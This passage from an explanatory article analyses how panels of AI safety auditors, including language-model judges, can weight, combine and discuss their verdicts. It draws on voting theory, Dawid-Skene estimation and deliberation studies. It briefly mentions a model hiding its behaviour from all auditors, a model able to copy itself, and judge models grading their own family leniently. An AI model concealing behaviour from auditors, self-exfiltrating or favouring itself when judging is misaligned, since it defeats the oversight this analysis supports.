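| Majority vote | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| Equal average of probabilities | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| One weight per model for all subjects | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| A separate weight for each subject | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Weighting helped most in the mixed panel, where it stopped the weaker models from worsening the result. But the mixed panel did no better than its best member, which the same seed questions could have identified.

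The harder problem in testing safety auditors is choosing realistic test cases. An examiner can only plant faults that somebody has already thought of. A team may learn to recognise planted faults and still miss real ones, and its test score would then give its judgments too much weight.

### When equal weights are safer

Suppose an auditor has got k of m test cases right. Putting k/m into the log-odds formula gives an infinite weight to anyone with a perfect score, even on three cases. Berend and Kontorovich analyse three ways of setting the weight: the log-odds of k/m when there are many cases, k/m minus one half when there are few, and

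ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)),

where α and β act like right and wrong answers that the decision-maker had counted before the test began. The last is the best possible rule if α and β correctly describe how skill varies among auditors. With both set to 1, which treats every level of skill as equally likely beforehand, the weights are:

| Test result | k/m − ½ | Log-odds of k/m | With α = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
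| 3 of 3 | 0.50 | Infinite | 1.39 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 1.61 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 2.11 |

Only comparisons within a column matter. The simple rule, k/m − ½, never gives an infinite weight, but Berend and Kontorovich note that it cannot take full advantage of one outstanding expert. They also show that k/m differs from an auditor's true skill by at most 1/(2√m) on average, which is 16 percentage points after 10 cases and 5 after 100.

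Errors of that size can make weighting worse than not weighting. The next table shows how often two hypothetical panels of three are right, with α = β = 1, no negative weights, and a coin toss to settle ties.

| True skills | One vote each | Weights from 3 cases each | Weights from 10 cases each | Weights from true skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 89.6% | 84.7% | 85.6% | 89.6% |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 79.2% | 81.4% | 87.1% | 90.0% |

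In the panel of equally skilled auditors, test scores differ only by luck, yet these differences often let one auditor overrule two others who are just as good. In the panel of unequally skilled auditors, three test cases barely help, but ten recover most of the possible gain.

A decision-maker can reduce the risk by initially assuming that the auditors are similar. Setting α to 8 and β to 2 means expecting each auditor to be right about 80% of the time. With ten test cases each, the equal panel is then right about 89% of the time and the unequal one about 85%.

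Equal weights are safer when the auditors have passed similar screening, when each has faced only a handful of test cases, or when the test cases differ from the systems they will audit. They are risky if some auditors may be no better than chance. A panel that chooses equal weights should at least use its test cases to exclude such auditors.

### Inferring skill from agreement

When there are no known answers, agreement between auditors still contains some information about skill. Suppose three auditors make independent errors, and each is equally reliable on safe and unsafe systems. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a₁₂ is the share of systems on which auditors 1 and 2 agree, and p₁ and p₂ are their skills, then

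2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The three pairs give three equations for three unknown skills. If auditors 1 and 2 agree on 82% of systems, and each agrees with auditor 3 on 58%, the first two must have 90% skill and the third 60%. (The equations would also hold at 10%, 10% and 40%, so somebody has to assume that most auditors are better than chance.)

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, credits them with being the first to address how to grade doctors without knowing the truth about their cases. Their method estimates each auditor's error rates from provisional answers, uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

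In the following example, five auditors examine ten systems. U means "unsafe" and S means "no problem found". D and E use the same test and always make the same mistakes. The bottom row shows the truth, which the person doing the calculation doesn't know.

| Auditor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S | S | U | S | S | U | S | U | S | S |
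| B | U | U | U | U | U | U | S | U | S | S |
| C | U | S | U | U | S | S | U | U | S | S |
| D | S | U | S | U | S | U | S | U | S | S |
| E | S | U | S | U | S | U | S | U | S | S |
| Truth | S→U | U→S | U | U | S | U | S | U | S | S |

Where the majority is wrong, as it is for systems 1 and 2, the bottom row shows the majority's verdict, an arrow and then the truth. A, B and C each judge eight systems correctly, and D and E each judge seven correctly.

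A simplified version of the method, with one skill per auditor and safe and unsafe equally likely beforehand, runs as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each system as the provisional answer.
2. Score each auditor against those answers. D and E get 90%, A and B get 80%, and C gets 60%.
3. Turn the scores into log-odds weights and vote again. On system 3, D and E now have a combined weight of 4.39 against 3.18 for A, B and C, so the answer changes from "unsafe" to "safe", which is wrong.
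4. Score the auditors again. D and E now get 100%, A and B 70%, and C 50%. Further rounds change nothing.

The two least skilled auditors appear perfect because each confirms the other's mistakes. The final answers are right for seven systems, one fewer than with a simple majority. Dawid and Skene's full method estimates detection and false-alarm rates separately and gives each system a probability instead of a fixed answer. But it also assumes that errors are independent given the truth. Kohli's language models shared many errors, which may be why the method did worse than a simple majority on one of his sets of problems.

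The method works well when there are many cases and the auditors are independent. Before using it, a panel should count auditors who share tools or data as one auditor. In the example, counting D and E as one would have left four votes, with the majority right about systems 3 to 10 and a tie on systems 1 and 2.

### Auditors who rate one another

Auditors often know each other's work, so a panel could ask one of them to rate the rest. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, model a rater who does not vote but sets the voters' weights. The rater judges each voter's skill by how often the two would agree. If the rater has skill r and the voter has skill p, the rater's estimate is

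rp + (1 − r)(1 − p).

A rater with 60% skill would estimate a 90% auditor's skill at 58% and a 60% auditor's at 52%. Both estimates are too low, but they are in the right order, as they always are when the rater is better than chance.

Ranking the auditors correctly by skill is often nearly enough. Abramowitz and colleagues give an example with voters who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Simple majority is right 82% of the time, and the best rule, which lets the strongest voter decide alone, is right 90% of the time. Voting with weights from a rater with only 60% skill is right 89.8% of the time. On the five-auditor panel, any rater who is better than chance produces the best rule, which is right 92.7% of the time.

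One rater is enough in this model. In simulations with skills spread evenly between 50% and 100%, five voters were right 89.7% of the time without a rater and 93.6% with one, and ten raters did no better than one. But a rater might be more useful as a voter. Taking one of five or eleven people off the panel to rate the others usually reduced accuracy when skills were evenly spread and some people could be worse than chance. A rater who is wrong more often than right gives good auditors negative weights, which can reverse the panel's answer.

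The model favors raters by assuming that they know exactly how often they would agree with each voter and that errors are independent. A real rater who shares a mistaken method with an auditor will often agree with that auditor and rate them too highly, as D and E did for each other. Auditors who compete for the same contracts also have a reason to give each other low ratings. A panel can ask for ratings before the audit begins and publish them, but it should still check them against a few test cases.

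### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the right answer without measuring anyone's skill. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give it. The group then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose a certain fault is hard to find, and auditors know from experience that about 40% of them flag a system that has it and 10% flag one that doesn't. Safe and unsafe systems are equally likely beforehand. An auditor who flags the system is then 80% sure that it is unsafe and predicts that 34% of auditors will flag it. One who finds nothing is 40% sure that it is unsafe and predicts 22%. If the system is unsafe, 40% of a large panel will flag it, well above the average prediction of 27%. If it is safe, only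 10% will flag it, below the average prediction of 23%. The method gives the right answer in both cases, whereas a majority vote would pass both systems.

The method works because each auditor's predicted share of flags falls between the share they expect if the system is unsafe and the share they expect if it is safe. The actual share in a large panel is at one end of that range, so the true answer is always more popular than predicted.

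In a small panel, chance can hide this difference. With five of these auditors, the method catches 66% of unsafe systems and raises false alarms on 8% of safe ones, while a majority vote catches 32% and raises false alarms on 1%. In this case, the method is equivalent to holding a system back when at least two auditors flag it. A decision-maker who knew the auditors' error rates could have set that threshold directly. The method helps when those rates are unknown, because it uses the auditors' predictions to supply the missing information.

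The method requires auditors to know how others tend to judge such systems, and they may well not know this for a new kind of fault. If the fault is so well hidden that unsafe systems get no more flags than safe ones, there is no informed minority for the method to find. The method is also easy to manipulate. If one of the five auditors flags the system and honestly predicts that 34% will flag it, the average prediction is 24%, above the 20% who did, and the answer is "safe". If that auditor instead predicts that nobody will flag it, the average falls to 18% and the answer becomes "unsafe".

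### What the verdicts rule out

Corrada-Emmanuel is more cautious. He works out which combinations of skills are logically possible given the verdicts, but doesn't estimate the skills themselves. This requires no known answers and no assumption about whether the auditors' errors are independent. In the simplest case, two auditors disagree about a system, so they can't both always be right.

The counts of verdicts alone can also limit how accurate the auditors could be. In the table of ten systems, A flagged only three and B passed only three. Suppose that u of the ten are unsafe. Then A detected at most 3/u of the unsafe systems, and B passed at most 3/(10 − u) of the safe ones. For both rates to be above 60%, u and 10 − u would both have to be less than 5, which is impossible. So either A detected no more than 60% of the unsafe systems or B passed no more than 60% of the safe ones. In fact,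 both rates were 60%.

Corrada-Emmanuel applied the method to 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. Two judges, GPT-4 and the people who compiled the dataset, said which answer was better or called it a tie. Their totals for the three verdicts differed so much that no set of correct answers would let both judges be right more than 46% of the time on every kind of case. Measured against a vote of human experts, GPT-4 was right about only 14% of the ties, far below that limit.

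With this result, a panel that requires every auditor to be right at least 70% of the time on both safe and unsafe systems can learn from the counts that at least one auditor has fallen short, but not which one. Agreement never reveals such a failure. D and E gave identical verdicts on all ten systems, so it is logically possible that both are perfect. The method also cannot show whether the question had a correct answer.

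### Skill that depends on the kind of fault

A single weight per auditor can hide large differences between kinds of fault. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three language models grade 3,000 AI messages from mental-health, companion and coaching conversations. The table shows the share of relevant messages that each model graded as a failure.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
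|---|---|---|---|
| Handling a crisis | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Keeping boundaries | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Giving safe advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

The judges disagreed systematically. Gemini was the most lenient in all three rows, and it scored messages from its own model family about one point higher on a 0-to-5 scale than the other two judges did. Claude found the most failures in crisis handling and advice, and GPT found the most in boundaries.

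Averaging the three judges' scores concealed much of Gemini's leniency. Gemini's scores for crisis handling were 1.89 points higher than a psychologist's, but the average of the three judges was only 0.26 points higher. In one conversation, a user was holding blades and the AI neither offered crisis resources nor involved a parent who was present. Gemini gave the reply full marks, and the judges' average for crisis handling was still above 3 out of 5.

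Keeman and Keeman therefore recommend separate weights for each kind of fault. For crisis handling, they give GPT and Claude 45% each and Gemini 10%. These exact weights deserve little confidence, because they depend on one psychologist and the crisis comparison covers only about 11 messages. Keeman and Keeman have also released a competing judge model. Weights can't correct a fault that all the judges share, and all three tended to mistake flattery for empathy. The judges agreed much better on whether a conversation contained a crisis, splitting on only 6.8% of messages, which is a reason to ask auditors specific yes-or-no questions in addition to asking for grades.

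### Gathering evidence and judging it

An auditor has to find evidence and interpret it, and may be good at only one of these. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, separated the two tasks by having one language model question the system under test and another grade the conversation. They call the questioner the auditor and the grader the judge. They tried many combinations of models on eight Norwegian safety scenarios, repeating each combination ten times.

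There were no correct grades to compare with, but there was a known difference between the ordinary models and copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. With the more capable questioners and graders, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time.

The system under test accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores, the questioner for 28% and the grader for 25%. These are partial shares, each calculated after allowing for the other two factors, so they need not add up to 100%. The estimates were too uncertain to show whether the questioner or the grader mattered more. When Gautam and colleagues added GPT-5 in both roles, the questioner's share rose to 39% and the grader's fell to 18%.

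Graders differed mainly in how strict they were. This largely cancels out when the same grader compares two systems, since a strict grader marks both down. Differences between questioners don't cancel in the same way, because a better questioner may expose a fault in one system that the other doesn't have. A company deciding between two models should therefore choose its questioners with particular care.

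Strictness matters more when the decision is whether a single system is safe enough to release, because it doesn't cancel out as it does when two systems are compared. Weak graders can also miss serious failures. Of the failures that GPT-5 graded as severe, the smallest grader rated 44% as minor or as no failure, while the two largest local models did so for about 10%. A panel can measure grading skill by giving all its auditors the same transcripts, but to learn who is good at finding faults, it has to let each auditor question the test systems independently.

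## What changes when the better informed confer first

A panel that knows which of its auditors are most skilled may want them to confer before everyone votes. In the five-auditor panel, these are the two strong auditors, who are right 90% of the time. Whether their meeting helps depends on what the three weak auditors, who are right 60% of the time, hear about it. The meeting can lower the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 87.7% to 86.4%, or raise it to 92.7%, the highest accuracy any rule can achieve with these five verdicts.

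### When the two strong auditors compare verdicts

As before, suppose that safe and unsafe systems are equally likely and that the auditors' errors are independent. The strong auditors are both right 81% of the time, both wrong 1% of the time, and disagree 18% of the time.

They might decide to present a united front. When they disagree, they toss a coin and both vote for the winning verdict, while the weak auditors vote on their own evidence. The joint verdict is right with probability 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. If it is right, the panel is right unless all three weak auditors are wrong, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. If it is wrong, the panel is right only if all three weak auditors are right, which has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216. The panel is therefore right with probability

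0.90 × 0.936 + 0.10 × 0.216 = 0.864.

The whole loss comes from cases in which the strong auditors disagree. If they don't meet, their votes cancel and the majority of the weak auditors decides, which is right 64.8% of the time. If they meet, the coin toss gives both their votes to one side at random, and the panel is right only 57.6% of the time.

If the weak auditors always follow the joint verdict, the panel is right exactly when that verdict is right, which is 90.0% of the time. The weak auditors no longer outvote two strong ones who agree, but their own evidence goes unused.

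The strong auditors could instead tell the others whether they agree with each other. If they do, everyone votes for their shared verdict. If they don't, each strong auditor votes for their own verdict and the weak auditors rely on their own evidence. The panel then always makes the same decision as the best weighted vote, so it is right 92.7% of the time. The table shows where each arrangement gains or loses.

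| Arrangement | Panel right when the strong auditors agree | Panel right when they disagree | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meeting | 92.7% | 64.8% | 87.7% |
| United front, others vote independently | 92.7% | 57.6% | 86.4% |
| United front, others always follow | 98.8% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| Strong auditors disclose whether they agree | 98.8% | 64.8% | 92.7% |

Strong auditors who confer should therefore disclose their disagreements and not settle them by a coin toss. If they announced a split but still both voted for the verdict that won the toss, the panel would be right 91.4% of the time.

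A joint report also misleads readers by hiding whether the auditors initially disagreed. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 10% and the two strong auditors jointly report that they found no problem. If the reader knows only that they would have settled any disagreement by tossing a coin, the probability of danger is 1.2%. It is 0.14% if the reader knows that they agreed, and still 10% if the reader knows that they disagreed. A company that releases a system only when the probability of danger is below 1% could therefore never justify a release from the joint report alone, but it could if the auditors disclosed that they had agreed.

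### Sharing evidence instead of conclusions

The strong auditors have so far exchanged only verdicts, so they cannot tell who is right when they disagree. They could also compare their test results and how sure they are. Suppose each auditor finds half of all systems clear and judges 99% of those correctly, and finds the other half unclear and judges 81% of those correctly. Each is still right 90% of the time overall. If the two auditors find systems clear independently of each other, at least one will find a given system clear 75% of the time. The pair can then follow the surer auditor and be right with probability 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.945. If the weak auditors settle the disagreements in which the strong auditors are equally sure, the panel's accuracy rises to 95.7%.

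Exchanging evidence also helps auditors avoid counting it twice. An auditor who hears that three colleagues consider a system unsafe can't tell whether they ran three tests or all read the same log. If the colleagues show what they found, the auditor can see whether they relied on the same log and, if so, count it once.

But evidence takes longer to explain than a verdict, so auditors will usually share only some of it, and what they choose to share can make the vote worse.

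### Which voting failures conferring repairs

In *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024) model discussion as an exchange of evidence. Each voter starts with evidence from some of the available sources and forms an opinion by adding it up. During the discussion, each voter shares the evidence from each of their sources with some probability, and listeners absorb what they hear with some probability. Everyone then votes on the evidence they now have.

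They identify three ways in which a majority vote can misuse the evidence its voters hold:

| Voting failure | Example in an audit | Effect of conferring |
|---|---|---|
| Overcounting widespread evidence | Three auditors read the same log and two ran separate tests, so the log influences three votes and each test only one | May reduce or worsen it |
| Neglecting unequal evidence | An auditor with ten relevant test results has one vote, as does an auditor with one | Usually reduces it |
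| Neglecting complementary evidence | One auditor finds that a password would let the model copy itself, and another finds that the model knows the password | Reduces it, provided nobody loses evidence they already had |

In the last example, neither finding is alarming alone. Complementary evidence can also be reassuring. Dietrich and Spiekermann adapt an example in which two voters want to reject extremist political candidates. One has evidence that a candidate is far to the left, and the other has evidence that the same candidate is far to the right. Each would vote to reject the candidate, but their combined evidence suggests that the candidate is a centrist.

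Dietrich and Spiekermann also measure how much less accurate a majority is than someone with evidence from every source could be. They call this the competence gap and divide it in two. The efficiency gap is the difference in accuracy between the majority and the full-information verdict, which uses everything that at least one voter knows. The information gap is the rest, which arises because some evidence is unknown to every voter.

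For example, suppose there are five equally informative sources. At the noise level in Dietrich and Spiekermann's simulations, somebody who knew all five would be right 86.8% of the time. If the auditors between them know only four, the full-information verdict is right 84.1% of the time, so the information gap is 2.7 percentage points. If their majority is right 75% of the time, the efficiency gap is 9.1 points.

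Conferring can close the efficiency gap because it spreads evidence the auditors already have. It can't close the information gap unless the discussion leads to something new, such as an idea for another test. If a model has hidden its behaviour from all five auditors, even a long discussion may not reveal it.

Voters who talk before voting can find out much less on their own. With five sources, a very large group that votes without talking is certain to match the ideal accuracy if each voter knows each source with a probability above 87%. If the voters talk first, it is enough for them to exceed that probability after the discussion, as long as new members keep contributing. A voter who starts with only 20% of the sources but absorbs 85% of what others share meets this condition.

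In most of Dietrich and Spiekermann's simulations, discussion made the majority more accurate. They found four kinds of exception:

- Each voter starts with different evidence, so the vote already counts every source once.
- Voters share very little but readily absorb what they hear.
- Some evidence is much easier to share than the rest.
- Some evidence is much easier to absorb than the rest.

In all four, discussion does harm by making a few pieces of evidence too influential. For example, suppose nine auditors have each run a different test, and each is right 69% of the time. If they vote without talking, the majority is right about 89% of the time. Now suppose one auditor circulates a test result and everyone else combines it with their own result. Each of the other eight now has better evidence, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time, because one result influences all nine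 votes. If all nine circulate their results, the panel is right about 93% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore recommend that everyone contribute substantially and that the discussion favour no particular evidence, but they don't require everyone to have equal influence. The better informed can speak more if they present all their important evidence, including what weakens their case. A briefing limited to the one striking transcript that everybody can understand would go against this advice.

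They also describe an unusual case in which even a balanced discussion can do harm. Suppose two of nine auditors have seen all the available evidence, while the other seven have seen none and abstain. The panel's decision then already uses everything its members know. If a discussion shares only part of that evidence, and that part happens to be misleading, the other seven may start to vote and overrule the two.

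### When it is enough to hear from dissenters

Auditors may be able to reach the verdict they would reach by sharing all their evidence without disclosing all of it. In *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, Ding and Pivato (2021) study honest members who take straw votes and disclose evidence only when they disagree with the current majority, since explaining it takes effort. Each piece of evidence is equally strong and supports one of two answers. Dissenters disclose evidence for their own view until nobody has a reason to continue or anything left to disclose.

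The outcome depends on how many members speak before the others reconsider. When one dissenter at a time discloses one piece of evidence, the group always reaches the full-information verdict if no two members start with the same evidence, at least one member's own evidence is evenly balanced, and either the public evidence is balanced at the start or somebody disagrees with it. If all dissenters speak at once, Ding and Pivato can guarantee this result only under stricter conditions, including that no more than four members have evidence that leans either way.

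Auditors can go wrong by conferring. Suppose four of eight auditors each have two pieces of evidence that a system is unsafe, three each have one piece that it is safe, and one has none. A straw vote goes four to three for "unsafe", and the three dissenters then disclose their evidence. Each of the first four now knows of three reasons to think the system safe and only two to think it unsafe, so all eight auditors conclude that it is safe. Since nobody dissents, the discussion ends without anyone adding up the eight pieces of evidence that the system is unsafe.

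If the three had spoken one at a time, the other side could have replied before the public evidence became too one-sided, and the panel would have reached the correct verdict.

Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, calculate how likely such failures are in very large groups. In their model, each member starts with the same number of pieces of evidence, drawn at random from a common stock. All dissenters speak at once and disclose everything they have for their own side. Suppose that the stock contains 100 pieces, of which 60 support the right answer and 40 the wrong one. For odd numbers of pieces per member, which rule out ties at the start, their theorem gives the following results:

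| Pieces each member starts with | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 39 | The majority is right at first, but then everyone switches to the wrong answer |
| 41 to 63 | The majority is right, then wrong, then right again |
| 69 to 79 | The majority is right and stays right |
| 81 or more | Everyone is right from the start |

(The theorem does not settle what happens at 65 or 67.)

The first straw vote favors the right answer because most of the evidence does. The mistaken minority then discloses all 40 pieces that support the wrong answer. If each member started with 39 pieces, nobody can have more than 39 that support the right answer, so everyone switches to the wrong one. If each started with 41 or more, a few members can hold out. They are now the dissenters, so they disclose all 60 pieces that support the right answer and persuade the rest.

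A simple vote by the same large group would have been right almost every time, even if each member had started with only one piece of evidence. Bauer and Haret consider it more realistic that members start with too little evidence, which makes their theorem rather discouraging. They also found in simulations that poorly informed groups could do better if evidence for the right answer was slightly harder to find. Supporters of the right answer were then more often in the minority at first, which gave them a reason to disclose what they knew.

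The theorem has little direct bearing on a panel of five. It assumes that members are equally skilled, weigh every piece of evidence equally and never reject any. In a group this small, the dissenters may not have all the evidence for their side. But a small panel can easily avoid the flaw the theorem describes by requiring everyone, including those who agree with the majority, to disclose their evidence.

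### Why some auditors should abstain

Even an auditor who wants only the right answer may do better to abstain. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer named this problem "the swing voter's curse" in 1996. A vote matters only when it changes the result, and a less informed voter is most likely to change it by cancelling the vote of someone who knows more.

Suppose the two strong auditors and one weak auditor are going to vote, and a second weak auditor is considering joining them. The new vote can change the result only if the other three are divided two to one and the newcomer sides with the one. The panel then settles the tie by a coin toss. But in these cases the two who agreed are right 79% of the time, so replacing their verdict with a coin toss lowers the panel's overall accuracy from 91.8% to 85.5%.

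If all five auditors are voting and one weak auditor drops out, accuracy falls from 87.7% to 85.5% because ties become possible. To raise accuracy, two of the weak auditors have to agree to abstain together.

Disclosure works better than this, because the weak auditors learn when their votes are useful. They effectively give up their votes when the strong auditors agree and use them when the strong auditors disagree, which raises accuracy to 92.7%. Auditors who abstain should still report any evidence they find, since someone else may need it.

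### Why auditors may not speak honestly

So far everyone has told the truth. Auditors who want different decisions from the same evidence may have a reason not to.

Suppose three auditors each run a test that is right 70% of the time, and the prior probability of danger is 50%. Two of them want to hold the system back if at least two tests flag it. The third considers a missed danger three times as bad as a false alarm, and so wants to hold the system back if even one test flags it. If all three report their results before a majority vote, the third auditor's report matters only when the other two tests disagree. In that case one test has flagged the system, so the third auditor wants to hold it back and will report a flag whatever their own test found. The others will expect this and ignore the report. They then have two useful results instead of three, and their judgment is right 70% of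 the time instead of 78.4%.

Peter Coughlan analysed this problem in 2000. *Subgroup deliberation and voting*, by Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran, summarizes his result. Honest discussion followed by honest voting breaks down if members have substantially different preferences and everyone knows it. If their preferences are similar enough, they can be honest under any voting rule.

Committee members can find it easier to be honest when they are unsure what the others want, but this depends on the voting rule. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2002) models a committee of three who all want to make the right choice but each have a private bias towards one option. Each may also have some evidence about which choice is right. They talk before voting, and nobody can verify what they say. Under majority rule, it is possible for the committee always to decide as it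 would if everyone knew all the evidence. Under unanimity this is impossible, and talking can cause mistakes that would not otherwise happen.

Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved that if members can talk freely before voting, every voting rule short of unanimity allows the same set of outcomes, which seems to make the choice of rule unimportant. Austen-Smith and Feddersen object that the proof relies on everyone voting the same way, so that no single vote can change the result. If members vote as though their votes matter, the rule makes a difference again. With four members for an option and three against, the option wins if it needs four votes and loses if it needs five.

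Giving every auditor a veto over a release protects against missed dangers, but it gives lenient auditors a reason to hide problems they find. Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran study a jury that can convict only if all its members agree. Jurors who convict easily always claim to have evidence of guilt, since jurors who need more evidence can block a conviction anyway. Similarly, if release requires every auditor's consent, lenient auditors have a reason to say "no problem found" even when they found one. If they do, the panel can use only the strict auditors' evidence.

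A panel can reduce this problem by letting the board or regulator set the acceptable level of risk and having the auditors report only their evidence and credences. An auditor who dislikes the chosen level may still be tempted to exaggerate, so the panel should ask for logs and test results that the other auditors can check. This stops auditors from inventing evidence, though they can still withhold it.

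### Following a leader

Auditors may follow a colleague because of that person's reputation or manner, even if the colleague is no better informed. Rivas and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2012), in *Deliberation, Leadership and Information Aggregation*, model a committee with one such leader. Some members want whatever the leader recommends, and the rest want the right answer. Everyone has equally good evidence and reports it in a straw poll before voting.

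If the leader is unbiased and a simple majority decides, everyone can be honest in the straw poll however many followers there are. But the number of followers affects whether the panel uses the information. Suppose nine members each have evidence that is right 70% of the time. With up to four followers, the leader and the other members have enough votes to act on the straw poll, and the panel is right 90.1% of the time. With five or more, the leader effectively decides alone, and the panel's accuracy falls to 70%.

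If a change from the status quo needs seven of the nine votes, followers will not all report honestly when there are three to six of them. They can then block the change but cannot pass it alone. A follower's report can therefore matter only when the leader supports the change, so the follower will report evidence for it whatever they found.

A biased leader makes honest discussion harder. When there are few followers, the leader's report matters only if the other members' evidence is evenly divided, and the leader will then report whatever suits their bias. Everyone can be honest only if the followers have enough votes to decide the outcome and the evidence is accurate enough to outweigh the bias. Even then, honesty adds little, because the panel still uses only the leader's evidence.

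Rivas and Rodríguez-Álvarez also consider two leaders, which is closer to the five-auditor panel. Their followers vote to change the status quo only if both leaders recommend it. If the status quo is to hold the system back, either leader can veto its release. With the two strong auditors as leaders, this is the rule that suited the five-auditor panel when a missed danger was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the weak auditors should use their own evidence when the leaders disagree.

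The model shows that a panel can't be more accurate than its leader once the followers control the vote, so the panel should choose whom to follow based on test results. It doesn't show that following skilled auditors is a mistake, because the leaders in the model are no better informed than anyone else.

### Can subgroups confer separately?

Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran find that letting jurors with similar standards of proof confer separately can work better than a single meeting of the whole jury. In their model, jurors have equally good evidence but differ in how much proof they require to convict. The jurors who convict easily say nothing useful in a full meeting. They have no reason to mislead one another when they meet separately, so they share their evidence honestly and vote accordingly. The stricter jurors do the same, and the verdict then reflects evidence from both groups.

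Both kinds of discussion can leave every juror at least as well off as voting without talking. Separate discussions can also do at least as well for everyone as a meeting of the whole jury, but Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran show this only for meetings in which each juror makes one yes-or-no statement. A longer or more elaborate meeting of the whole jury might do better.

Their result doesn't justify dividing auditors by skill. People in these subgroups are honest because they want the same decision, but two highly skilled auditors may disagree about how much risk to accept. The result also depends on requiring unanimity. Under majority rule, a subgroup that votes as a bloc can overrule better auditors. If the three weak auditors in the five-auditor panel confer and all vote for whatever most of them believe, they win every vote and the panel is right only 64.8% of the time.

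Auditors are still more likely to share evidence with colleagues who have the same tolerance for false alarms. The two strong auditors should therefore find out whether they agree on how much risk is acceptable before they rely on each other's reports. If they do agree, they may be more honest in a private meeting than in one with the whole panel, but they should disclose what evidence they exchanged and where they disagreed.

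### Will the others still investigate?

Weak auditors who expect a briefing from better colleagues have less reason to work hard, because their own verdicts are less likely to decide the outcome. In the five-auditor panel, each weak auditor's verdict decides the outcome 22% of the time without a meeting, but only 8.6% of the time if the strong auditors meet and disclose whether they agree. The meeting gives the strong auditors more reason to work hard, since each one's chance of deciding the outcome rises from 30% to 38%.

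*Information Acquisition in Deliberative Democracies* (Domènech-Gironell, Lorecchio and Tejada, 2024) models citizens who all want the right answer and share their findings honestly, but need effort to get better information. Some may investigate less because they can rely on what others find, while others may investigate more because everyone who trusts them will vote as they do. In one possible outcome, a single expert investigates and everyone else copies the expert's conclusion.

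Discussion can then make the vote more or less accurate, depending on how much work it takes to gather information and how many people vote. The expert may do too little work, since one person does it and everyone benefits. Without discussion, citizens can settle on each doing the same amount of work. If information is easy enough to gather, this arrangement breaks down once they can share their findings. It can last if each improvement in accuracy takes more work than the last. In that case the majority reaches the same decision with or without discussion, although citizens who have talked are more confident in it.

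If the weak members of the five-auditor panel stop investigating and guess, disclosure still gives the right answer 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% if everyone works and nobody confers. The strong auditors' effort matters more than the weak auditors'. If the weak auditors guess, conferring helps only as long as each strong auditor is right more than 87.7% of the time. If the weak auditors keep working, that threshold falls to about 84%.

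A panel can protect this effort by collecting every auditor's findings and verdict in writing before the strong auditors meet. Some of the systems should be test cases with known answers, so that an auditor who has stopped investigating will get a poor score. The written verdicts also record what each auditor believed before hearing from the others, which the panel needs to measure their skill.

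## Who should speak or vote first

Auditors who vote one after another, each seeing the earlier votes, may stop using their own evidence. Economists call this herding, and a run of such votes is a cascade. Even careful, honest auditors can herd. If the earlier votes are stronger evidence than an auditor's own test, copying them makes the auditor more likely to be right, but the copied vote gives the next auditor no new evidence.

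### Three auditors voting in turn

Suppose one auditor is right 80% of the time and two are right 70% of the time. Safe and unsafe systems are equally likely beforehand, errors are independent, and each auditor votes for the answer that seems more probable. A simple majority decides. The best auditor has a log-odds weight of 1.39 and the others have 0.85 each. If the best auditor votes first, the vote can go like this:

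1. The best auditor's test finds a danger, so they vote "unsafe".
2. The second auditor's test finds no problem. It counts for 0.85 and the first vote for 1.39, so the second auditor also votes "unsafe". They would have voted the same way if their own test had found a danger.
3. The third auditor knows this and learns nothing from the second vote. Their test also finds no problem, but they face the same choice as the second auditor and vote "unsafe" too.

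The panel votes three to none, although two of the three tests found no problem and together outweigh the first. The panel is right only when the best auditor is right, which is 80.0% of the time.

If the best auditor votes second, the first vote reveals what the first auditor found. The best auditor's evidence outweighs that vote, so the second vote reveals what the best auditor found. If the two disagree, the third auditor's evidence is strong enough to break the tie. The panel is then right 82.6% of the time, the same as in a secret vote. The table also shows the results if the best auditor is right 90% of the time.

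| Best auditor votes | Best auditor has 80% skill | Best auditor has 90% skill |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Second | 82.6% | 90.0% |
| Last | 82.6% | 86.8% |

In a group of three auditors, one with 90% skill outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. That auditor should not vote last, because the other two could form a majority first. If the best auditor's skill is below 84.5%, the other two should prevail when they agree. In that case the best auditor should not vote first, because doing so keeps the others from voting on their own judgment.

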